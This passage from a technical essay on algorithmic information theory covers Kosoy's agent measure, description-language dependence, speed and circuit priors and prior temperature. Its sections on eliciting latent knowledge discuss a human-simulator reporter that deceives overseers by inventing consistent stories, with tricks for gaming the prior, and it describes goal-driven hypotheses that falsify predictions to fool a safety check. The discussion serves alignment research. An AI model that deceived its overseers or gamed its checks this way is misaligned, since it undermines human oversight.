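A rock does the same thing in every situation, so its policy takes only a few bits to specify. Its score cannot exceed that number of bits, whatever goal we attribute to it.

A policy can score highly even though "the best policy for U and ζ" is itself a short description. Kosoy originally addressed this problem by counting computing resources as well as program length, since choosing good actions can take much more work than evaluating outcomes. Kosoy later found that length alone also gives a meaningful measure, because Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable and no program can find the best policy for it exactly.

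Kosoy also conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals. If a policy scored high enough on two goals, the best policy for one would also be nearly the best for the other. For such agents, behaviour would reveal much more about goals than Mindermann and Armstrong's results suggest. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was probably false, though a different version might hold.

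### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description gives its outputs directly as a function of its inputs, and an *agent* description gives the goal that its outputs serve. A device description suits a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. An agent description suits the network that chooses AlphaGo's moves, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. The paper gives both kinds of description equal prior probability and applies Bayes's rule to the observed behaviour.

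Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own previous move, which still allows more than 10^14 deterministic devices. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually took a best available step. The table gives the bits needed to encode each path under each description, converted from the natural logarithms they report.

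| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Changing its target on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to one. The inefficient route to the blue balloon favours one even more strongly, because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. For the path that changes target, the agent description has to allow changes of goal. Otherwise it takes 133 bits, and the device description is shorter. The random path contains 200 bits of random choices, so neither description compresses it.

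The results depend on which goals and devices the comparison includes. The wall-following path counts as a device partly because the only available goals are balloons. A goal such as "keep moving along the walls" might have changed that classification.

A Solomonoff prior over devices limits how strongly observed behaviour can favour an agent over a device. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device description can contain an interpreter that runs any agent, so it needs at most a fixed number of bits more than the agent's description. If the interpreter takes 300 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^300 to one, however much behaviour we observe. A prior that penalises running time greatly weakens this limit.

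### Pointers that pass the tests

A recording can pass the test in *Agents and Devices*. The test uses only the triangle's path, so a triangle that replays a stored route to the magenta balloon gets the same score as one that plans that route. Kosoy's measure excludes a simple replay because it also considers what the policy would do in other situations, and a stored route wouldn't reach the balloon if someone moved it.

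A program that relays a real agent's responses passes both tests, because neither test distinguishes an agent from something that reliably reports what an agent would do. Suppose the program contains a pointer to a person in a world model, sends that person each new question and returns the reply. Its inputs and outputs match the person's, so it gets the same score as the person, even if the pointer takes only 1,000 bits.

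Both tests also take the inputs and outputs as given, so neither counts the bits of a decoder that produced them. A rock whose decoder contains a complete model of a person could score as highly as the person. The requirement that a decoder be clearly shorter than any program that works without the rock would exclude this case.

A short pointer can also limit a real person's score. Suppose a program uses 160,000 bits to specify a deterministic world and another 50,000 for the address, the decoder and the instructions for inserting new situations. This program describes the person's policy, so the person cannot score more than 210,000 on Kosoy's length-only measure, even if listing the person's synapses would take 10^15 bits.

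## How the description language changes the count

Every length so far depends on the reference machine. If a language had a single command that meant "decode this rock into this person's answers", the rock hypothesis's 1,021-bit table would be part of the language instead of the program, and a count of the program's bits would not include it.

### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved that a change of language can alter lengths only by a limited amount. Let U and V be two universal languages, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each. An *interpreter* for V in U is a string of bits that, placed in front of any V program, makes U produce the output that V would produce. Let K_U(V) be the length of the shortest one. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a short proof that

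K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x).

1. Take the shortest V program for x, which has K_V(x) bits.
2. Put the shortest interpreter for V in front of it.
3. U now prints x, so the combined string is a U program for x, and the shortest U program for x can't be longer.

Swapping U and V gives a bound in the other direction. The interpreter does not depend on x, so the same constant works for every string.

The odds between two hypotheses A and B depend on the gap between their lengths. Moving from U to V can shorten A by at most K_U(V) bits and lengthen B by at most K_V(U) bits, so the gap changes by at most

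K_U(V) + K_V(U).

A hypothesis that leads by more than this sum in one language also leads in the other. However, the theorem puts no limit on the size of the interpreters, and for some pairs of languages they are very large.

### A language with the decoder built in

Müller's example starts with an ordinary computer and a string of a million random bits. He defines a second computer that prints this string when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the second computer passes the remaining bits to the ordinary one, so it can still run every program the ordinary one can. The string has a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary computer and more than one half on the second.

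We can build a similar language, R, for the rock. A program that starts with 1 is an ordinary program with one extra bit in front. If a program starts with 0, R runs the rest of it to get a series of clock readings, then replaces each reading with the person's answer from a built-in table. The rock hypothesis becomes about 1,020 bits shorter, because its decoder is now one bit. By the invariance theorem,

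K_U(x) − K_R(x) ≤ K_U(R),

where x is the record. If x takes 1,000 bits in the ordinary language and 50 in R, an interpreter for R takes at least 950 bits. It has to contain the answers in some form, just as the decoder did.

Even in R, the rock is unnecessary, because the command needs only clock readings in the right order, and a loop that counts to 1,000 produces them in fewer bits than describing a rock's physics takes. R also saves no bits after question 1,000, because each later answer needs a new table entry, as it does in any other language.

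No language can give every record a short program. At most two strings can have one-bit programs, and by the same counting argument, most strings have no short program in any language. The designer of R therefore needs to know in advance which records to give short programs.

Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a programmer who "cheats" by making a long string a built-in variable j of a new programming language. "Print j" is then a short program, but compiling it to assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor, produces a program that contains the whole string. They consider assembly language fairly unbiased. Someone could also build the string into the processor, but Rathmanner and Hutter regard such a design as clearly unnatural.

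### How long are real interpreters?

John Tromp designed a very small universal language to make such constants concrete. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, gives compact interpreters for it and uses it to derive explicit upper bounds on program length. It is based on the *lambda calculus*, a notation in which every program is a function. His entry for the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, describes the whole encoding:

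- 00 begins the definition of a function.
- 01 applies one function to another.
- A run of n ones followed by a zero refers to the input of the nth enclosing function, counting outwards.

The function that returns its input unchanged is therefore written 0010. The code for the function that takes x, y and z and applies x(z) to y(z) is 23 bits long. The universal machine reads a function in this code from its input, applies it to the rest of the input and turns the result back into bits.

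An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, takes 170 bits according to the programmer Justine (2022), while an earlier one by Tromp takes 206. Both lengths are upper bounds and depend on conventions about input and output. The 170 bits indicate how briefly a universal machine can be described when the language suits it. They don't measure the bits needed to translate between languages, because a language needs no interpreter to run its own programs. An interpreter that runs as an ordinary executable file takes 383 bytes, or 3,064 bits.

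| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus, written in itself | 170 |
| Address of a cubic metre and a second | about 330 |
| Address at the Planck scale | about 820 |
| Interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, in binary lambda calculus | 893 |
| Literal record of 1,000 answers | about 1,021 |
| Binary lambda calculus as an executable file | 3,064 |
| Hutter's estimates for the laws of physics | 16,000 to 160,000 |
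| Interpreter for a full-featured version of the language Lisp, in binary lambda calculus | 163,654 |
| List of a brain's synapses | over 10^15 |

These figures come from different languages, so only large differences between them mean much. An address takes about as many bits as a small interpreter, so a change of language could reverse the order of two physical hypotheses that differ only in having a 330-bit address or an 820-bit one. The landmark search that had to define a star, a planet and a surface in 140 bits is even more sensitive, since a command for "local peak of density" might decide whether those definitions fit. The difference between a minimal language and an ordinary, useful one such as Lisp can be as many bits as it takes to write down the laws of physics.

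### Müller's search for a natural language

Müller tried to remove the dependence on the language by assigning probabilities to the computers themselves. He started from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. The ordinary computer must read about a million bits to imitate the one with the built-in string, which can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1.

He turns this into a random walk. A universal computer reads a random bit and then behaves like some computer, possibly a different one. The walk moves to that computer, which reads another random bit, and so on. The walk excludes bits that would lead to a non-universal computer. If the walk came to spend a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares would form a *stationary distribution*. Averaging over all computers with these weights would then give every string a probability that did not depend on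 the choice of machine.

Müller proved that no such distribution exists. His proof constructs an endless series of universal computers, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it becomes an ordinary computer, and otherwise it becomes the next computer in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first computer, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The chance of never leaving it is

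1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289,

so the walk can wander off for good. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each member mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, a particular sequence of input bits resets every computer in the set to the same machine, so the walk keeps returning to it. But someone has to choose the set, and Müller shows that no set is uniquely best. Relabeling the outputs of all the computers in a working set by the same reversible, computable rule produces another set that works equally well, with the probabilities attached to the new labels. For example, the rule might swap the person's 1,000 answers with a string of 1,000 zeros and leave every other output unchanged. The answers then get the probability the zeros had before.

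The rule that exchanges the strings is a decoder. Müller makes the same point about physics, where the state of a gas can be written as a string in many formats, and about computers, where the output on a machine's tape can be read in more than one way. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will fail because of this freedom to rename. His theorems cover only his own construction and its variants, and he argues for the wider claim by analogy. The analogy is persuasive because any rival method would also have to justify choosing one way of writing things down.

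### A bad language can do lasting harm

A poor choice of language delays learning to predict but does not prevent it. The choice changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, so *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that prediction works with any universal machine. This guarantee does not extend to an agent that also chooses its actions.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's prior with a choice of actions to maximize expected reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and take any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter build a prior that makes AIXI follow it:

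1. Start with an ordinary universal prior over environments.
2. Add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any other action.
3. Give the added environment 1,024 times the weight of the ordinary prior.

While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weight never changes. The agent expects less than 1/1,024 from any other action, so it keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same and scores worse than random guessing.

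They also construct a prior that makes every action look equally good for the first m steps. The machine that defines this prior reads m bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, so on average the actions have no effect on what happens.

Requiring short interpreters in both directions would rule out the scrambling machine if m is large, because it needs m extra bits to run any ordinary program. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude because it can run ordinary programs with only 10 extra bits in this example. For the other direction, Leike and Hutter show that the interpreter needs at most enough bits to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the number 1/1,024, plus a constant. For a simple policy on a compact machine, that might be a few hundred bits. A language can ruin an agent's behaviour without containing any long string, whereas R had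 to contain a thousand answers to help the rock.

More exploration reduces the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts on it for a while. Leike and Hutter warn that thorough exploration can require actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

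When nobody has tried an action or asked the person a question, the data do not distinguish hypotheses that differ only about that action or answer. Whichever hypothesis the description language favoured at the start therefore remains favoured.

### Does a short program deserve more belief?

Defenders of Solomonoff's method sometimes claim that it justifies Ockham's razor. His predictors favour sequences with short programs, and he proved that they converge to the truth for any computable source. A preference for simplicity would then seem to lead to the truth.

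In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) argues that this reasoning is circular. He relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) about *effective* sources, which are those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. One can obtain a Solomonoff predictor by choosing a universal machine and feeding it random bits, or by choosing an effective prior that gives some weight to every effective source and averaging their predictions. The theorem states that these two methods produce exactly the same class of predictors, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior.

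The argument for Ockham's razor then becomes the claim that predictors built on the assumption of an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. Any Bayesian predictor with a countable list of hypotheses has the same guarantee. If the true source has weight W, the total expected error is at most −log W, whatever the reason for that weight. A predictor that gave half its prior weight to one source with a million-bit description would also converge, as long as it gave every other effective source some weight. Sterkenburg concludes that the preference for short programs is an inductive assumption that the convergence proof does not show to be true.

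For years, Solomonoff considered the need to choose a machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. He later accepted the choice as a subjective but unavoidable way to include prior information.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend a more objective view. They call the machine built around one string a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in specially designed cases. A natural machine, in their sense, does not make arbitrary, intuitively complex strings look simple. They adopt Hutter's *short compiler assumption*, that any two natural systems have short interpreters for each other. Under this assumption, all natural machines give roughly the same description lengths, so the choice among them matters little. They also suggest arguing about encoding schemes instead of machines, because it is easier to say whether an encoding looks natural.

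They admit that testing for a short interpreter requires an agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural machine is circular. Leike and Hutter raise the same objection. The defence is still adequate when a lot of data separates the hypotheses, because a constant of a few thousand bits then makes little difference. It is much weaker when one hypothesis leads by only a few hundred bits, because "short" has no agreed value and real interpreters are often longer than the lead.

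Despite Sterkenburg's criticism, someone who adopts a simplicity prior in a given language must still count the decoder's bits. The criticism is that the prior provides no independent reason to believe that shorter programs in that language are more likely to describe the world.

### Who chooses, and what survives the choice

No theorem selects the language, so the person who uses the prior must choose it. A language chosen before seeing the record is easier to defend, because it would be R only by luck. Treating built-in commands as background knowledge also helps. Rathmanner and Hutter would supply such knowledge to every hypothesis as free input. If the table in R is free input, any program can copy the answers from it, with or without a rock.

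For a short record, the verdict may depend on which reasonable language is used. Reading seven answers off a rock takes a seven-bit table, and almost any change of language could shift the count by more than that. With 1,000 unpatterned answers, the rock's decoder is short only in a language that already contains most of the record. If the decoder must answer every question as the person would, it is short only in a language that contains a model of the person.

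The advantage of physics with an address over a list of synapses is also secure against a change of description language. Reversing an advantage of about 10^15 bits would take interpreters of that total length, and the Lisp interpreter is billions of times shorter. Nobody knows the length of the shortest explicit model of the person, so we can't say whether physics with an address has a secure advantage over that model.

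The comparison between physics and the literal record of 1,000 answers is less secure than its margin suggests, because it depends on the description language. A language with the laws of physics as a built-in command would shorten the physical hypothesis by 16,000 to 160,000 bits. The address would then take about 330 bits, and the physical hypothesis would be shorter than the record if the decoder and the chance events took fewer than about 690 more. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a language is biased or just contains well-tested science.

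For a definition of a person, the important comparison is between a physical program that accepts new questions and one that only replays history. If accepting a question takes 1,000 extra bits, a language with a basic command for "edit this memory and resume the simulation" could remove most of those bits. Other languages might widen the gap. Adding more recorded answers would not correct a bad choice of language.

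## Charging for running time, or more for each bit

The simplicity prior ignores running time, so a program can list 2^1000 strings or run a universe from its beginning without losing any weight. Penalizing long computations might remove such hypotheses, and so might dividing a program's weight by more than two for each bit.

### Logarithmic and proportional charges

Levin's complexity measure, Kt, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

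Kt(x) = the smallest value of L(p) + log t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one more bit of program, so a million steps cost about 20 bits and a billion steps about 30.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this measure into a prior by giving each program a weight of 2^(−L)/t. Schmidhuber's earlier *speed prior* starts from FAST, a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i−L) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the prior gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i), and within a phase each program has its usual weight of 2^(−L). A program that needs t steps first finishes in about phase L + log t, which gives it a total weight of about

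2^(−(L + log t)) × 2^(−L) = 2^(−2L)/t.

Filan and colleagues prove this up to a constant factor, so the speed prior counts each bit of the program twice. For example, a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program that takes 32 steps have equal weight under Levin's charge, but the speed prior gives the shorter program 32 times the weight of the longer one.

A proportional charge instead adds one bit for every fixed number of steps. At one bit per billion steps, going from 10^18 to 10^21 steps adds about 10^12 bits, compared with about 10 bits under a logarithmic charge.

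The table compares the charges for 1,000 answers, leaving out small overheads. It assumes that the 900-bit decoder takes 10^18 steps per answer and that physics, address and decoder together take 100,000 bits. The synapse model also takes 10^18 steps per answer, enough for 10^14 synapses to update a thousand times per second for ten seconds.

| Hypothesis | Length L | Steps t | L + log t | 2L + log t | L + one bit per billion steps |
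|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal record | 1,021 | 2,000 | 1,032 | 2,053 | 1,021 |
| Slow 900-bit decoder | 900 | 10^21 | 970 | 1,870 | 10^12 |
| All strings plus an index | 1,021 | 10^304 | 2,031 | 3,052 | 10^295 |
| Physics with an address | 100,000 | 10^120 | 100,400 | 200,400 | 10^111 |
| List of synapses | over 10^15 | 10^21 | over 10^15 | over 2 × 10^15 | over 10^15 |

### Enumerations, decoders and tables

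Listing all strings was already slightly worse than the literal record, and a logarithmic charge for running time puts it about 1,000 bits further behind. Running all programs has the same problem. Schmidhuber notes that FAST prints each string almost as quickly as the string's fastest program, apart from a constant factor. But that factor is about 2^L for a program of L bits, because FAST spends most of its time on other programs. Selecting the program's output takes L bits for the index and another L for the time.

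The same trade-off applies to any search by trial and error. A program can omit k bits of its text and test all 2^k possibilities instead, but the logarithmic charge for running time adds about k bits back.

Under a logarithmic charge, a slow decoder's 10^21 steps add only 70 bits, so it still beats the literal record. Under the proportional charge, each answer adds a billion bits to the decoder's total but only one bit to a table's, so the decoder can never catch up. To overtake a table in the long run, a decoder would have to take fewer than a billion steps per answer.

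Neither charge has much effect on a large table that is quick to use. Reading a billion-bit table takes at least a billion steps, which add 30 bits under the logarithmic charge and one bit under the proportional one.

### Running the universe for 400 bits

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates how much computation the universe can have performed. A system's energy limits how many times per second it can change from one distinguishable state to another. Applying this limit to all the matter within the horizon gives roughly the square of the universe's age in Planck times, or about 10^120 operations, on about 10^90 bits. The base-2 logarithm of 10^120 is about 399, so a logarithmic charge for running time adds only about 400 bits to physics with an address, and the total is still far below the length of the synapse list.

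At any ordinary rate, a charge proportional to running time rules out this hypothesis. Keeping the charge below 10^15 bits would require a rate of one bit per 10^105 steps. Lloyd estimates that computers had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations in total by 2001. At that rate, the charge for all of them would be 2 × 10^(−74) bits, so it would have no effect on any program people could run.

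Lloyd's figure is a lower bound for simulating the universe on a quantum computer. An ordinary computer simulating a quantum system directly would store a number for every joint state of the system's parts. For 10^90 quantum bits, that is 2^(10^90) numbers, so even a logarithmic charge for running time would be at least 10^90 bits. A simulation that only has to get people's answers right may not need the full quantum state, but nobody knows how many steps it would take. The claim that physics remains viable under a logarithmic charge therefore depends on a quantum reference machine or an efficient classical shortcut.

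A logarithmic charge for running time also adds few bits to hypotheses in which the inhabitants of a simulated universe write the program's output. Schmidhuber considers an observer in a universe computed by FAST who builds a machine that runs FAST again. If later steps of the observer's universe don't become much harder to compute, the inner simulation is slower than the outer one only by a constant factor. Suppose the inhabitants spend a billionth of their universe's steps on simulating ours. The hypothesis that includes them then takes a billion times as many steps as a direct simulation of our universe, which adds only 30 bits.

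### True theories that are slow to run

One objection to penalizing running time is that a true theory may take many steps to compute. A 400-bit penalty is modest, since it would be offset by 400 yes-or-no answers that the theory predicts correctly and its rivals predict no better than chance. The problem is more serious if the true theory takes exponentially many steps.

Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor using the weights 2^(−L)/t learns any source whose probabilities a program can compute, or estimate to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. Suppose a deterministic 900-bit program takes n³ steps to print n answers. Its weight is 2^(−900)/n³. By the same count as for Solomonoff's predictor, the predictor can give the correct answer a probability of one half or less at most 900 + 3 log n times, or about 960 times in a million answers. If the program takes 2^n steps, the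 limit is 900 + n, which is more than the number of answers and so guarantees nothing.

The speed prior has a similar guarantee for deterministic sources, but noisy sources are harder because the prior counts each input bit twice. A program that predicts coin tosses has to read each toss as an input bit, so the extra penalty grows with every toss. Filan and colleagues suspect that the prior has no comparable guarantee for noisy sources, but they have not settled the question.

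Schmidhuber accepts the speed prior's consequences for physics. If the universe came from that prior, a short, fast program would generate every apparently random event, and the decay times of widely separated neutrons would follow a hidden pattern, which he suggests looking for. He also infers that the universe has at most a 2^(−n) chance of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far, unless we are still in an early period whose states are much harder to compute than later ones. But if large quantum computers work as theory predicts, nature performs computations that would probably take an ordinary computer exponential time, which is some evidence that the laws of physics are not chosen to save running time.

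A strong time charge may also favour shallow rules over accurate models of a person. The earlier rule that gives each yes a probability of 0.9 needs about 0.47 bits per answer, so even a perfect model saves at most that much. If that model takes 10^18 steps to simulate ten seconds of thought, the proportional charge adds a billion bits per answer, and the shallow rule wins however many answers the person gives.

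### Counting logic gates

In the example of the AI that guards a diamond, the human simulator was 9,000 bits shorter than the direct translator. A logarithmic penalty on running time could favor the translator only if the simulator took more than 2^9000 times as long to run. AI safety researchers have therefore considered a *circuit prior*, which penalizes each logic gate in a circuit that performs the whole computation. A circuit has no loops, so an operation that a program repeats a million times needs a million copies of its gates. This makes the circuit prior much like a penalty proportional to running time.

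*Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that penalising running time favours the direct translator, although the human simulator might seem to benefit because a person's model of the world is smaller than the predictor's. No reporter of limited size can work out perfectly what a person would conclude, so more computation improves its answers. The direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to do its own reasoning.

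This argument requires training questions that are too hard for the simulator to answer correctly with little computation. Translation must also improve the answers more per gate than any other shortcut would. Checking the answers for consistency makes cheating harder, but a reporter could imitate a person on questions people can answer and make up a simple, consistent story for the rest.

A stronger version also asks how much a reporter reveals about its predictor M. Let c be the number of gates. The score to minimize is approximately

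c(f) + c(M) − c(M′),

where M′ is the smallest predictor with which the reporter f still gives the correct answers. For the direct translator f⁺, M′ should be about as large as M. The human simulator f⁻ only needs the part H that models the human. The translator therefore wins if

c(f⁺) < c(f⁻) + c(M) − c(H).

If M has a trillion gates and H has 100 billion, the translator can be up to 900 billion gates larger than the simulator and still be preferred.

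A human simulator might try to improve its score by refusing to work with other predictors. Several such tricks are known:

- It can store some of M's gates and compare them with those of the predictor it receives. Each stored gate adds one gate to M′ but at least one to the simulator, so there is no gain.
- It can check only the predictor's size. The approximate formula allows this trick, but the exact score depends on how probable M is among all the predictors that pass the check. About 2^(c(M)) circuits have that size, so the check reveals almost nothing about M.
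- It can test a few results that M computes, chosen so that almost no other circuit would produce them. If the test uses far fewer gates than it pins down, the translator's advantage shrinks to the size of the test. Such a test looks hard to build, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

The translator also loses its advantage if M's circuit is small compared with the translator's. This is less likely when size is measured in gates rather than bits, since a Game of Life predictor with a trillion cell states takes few bits as a program but at least a trillion gates as a circuit. For the same reason, a circuit prior excludes physics with an address, which would need about 10^120 gates, while a table of 1,000 answers needs only a few thousand. Like other penalties on running time, a circuit prior favours stored answers.

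### A steeper charge for every bit

Another proposal ignores running time and gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L/T). T is called the *temperature*, by analogy with physics, where high-energy states become less probable as a system cools. The ordinary simplicity prior has T = 1. At T = 1/2, each additional bit divides the weight by four instead of two.

*A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (2008) develops this analogy for program length, and *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) extends it to running time. Apart from a term for the output, the extended version weights a program by 2^(−aL)/t^b. Levin's charge has a = b = 1, the speed prior has a = 2 and b = 1, and a temperature of T corresponds to a = 1/T and b = 0. For the ordinary prior, with a = 1 and b = 0, no program can compute the sum of all the weights. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*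 shows that the sum is computable if a is at least 1 and b is greater than 0.

The motivating case for a lower temperature is a computer powerful enough to run Solomonoff induction as a safety check on another system's plans. Some hypotheses are faithful world models of more than 1,000 bits. Others add a goal to such a model, and may make false predictions when these serve the goal. If stating the goal takes only one more bit, the faithful model is favoured by only two to one. Reducing the goal-driven hypothesis to one part in 10^10 requires 2^(1/T) = 10^10, so T is about 0.03 and each bit counts as about 33 bits.

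Lowering T increases the penalty per bit for every hypothesis, but the evidence counts the same as before. The 900-bit decoder catches up with a fair coin, which needs one bit per answer, after about 900 answers at T = 1 and about 30,000 at T = 0.03. Differences between languages also grow. A 206-bit interpreter can change the odds by a factor of 2^206 at T = 1 and about 2^6,840 at T = 0.03.

A lower temperature also penalizes hypotheses that consist of many equivalent programs. Suppose a program for a physical theory must use 1,000 arbitrary bits to choose a coordinate system. If a tenth of the choices give the right output, the programs that make those choices have a combined weight at T = 1 that is a tenth of what the theory would have without the choice, a loss of 3.3 bits. At T = 1/2, the loss is 1,003 bits.

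One response is to replace the 1,000 arbitrary bits with a fixed loop that runs all 2^1000 choices, then sort the outputs and print the one at a stated position. Identical outputs are next to each other in the sorted list, so if they make up a tenth of it, about four bits are enough to point to one of them. This works when the outputs match exactly and running time isn't counted, but adding the logarithm of the running time to the bit count would bring back about 1,000 bits.

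### An interpreter can undo the steeper charge

Suppose hypotheses may use random bits, and that those bits are counted in the likelihood instead of the program's length. A hypothesis can then be an interpreter that reads its program from the random bits. The interpreter is a single short program that implements the ordinary prior at T = 1.

With Tromp's 206-bit interpreter and T = 0.03, the costs are:

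| Hypothesis | Stated directly | Through the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful model, 1,000 bits | 33,200 | 6,840 + 1,000 = 7,840 |
| Goal-driven model, 1,001 bits | 33,233 | 6,840 + 1,001 = 7,841 |

Both models get far more weight from the route through the interpreter, where the odds are again two to one. In general, with an interpreter of c bits, the higher charge has little effect on programs longer than about c/(1 − T) bits, which is about 212 bits here. Applying the higher charge to random bits too would block this route, but each coin toss would then add 33 bits to the charge, and the prior would have the same difficulty with noise as the speed prior.

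According to the analysis that raised the one-bit case, lowering the temperature would make the safety check less reliable. Halving T might turn a reported 5 per cent risk into a much smaller one, even though the hypotheses' predictions stay the same. This objection is convincing because the check needs accurate probabilities. The interpreter calculation also suggests that lowering the temperature might not remove the hypotheses it was meant to.

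If the unwanted hypothesis is the shorter one, penalizing each bit more increases its lead. At T = 1/2, the human simulator's lead over the direct translator grows from 9,000 bits to 18,000, and the lead of a physical program that only replays history over one that accepts new questions grows from 1,000 bits to 2,000.

Raising T narrows these leads but cannot reverse them. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (Imafuku, 2025) shows how padding that doesn't affect a program's output can produce such flatter weightings. If the number of possible paddings grows by a factor of μ with each added symbol, sampling evenly from all padded programs gives a program of L bits a weight of μ^(−L). Unrestricted binary padding has μ = 2, which gives the ordinary prior. More restricted padding can lower μ to 1, where length no longer matters and the human simulator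 and the direct translator have equal weight.
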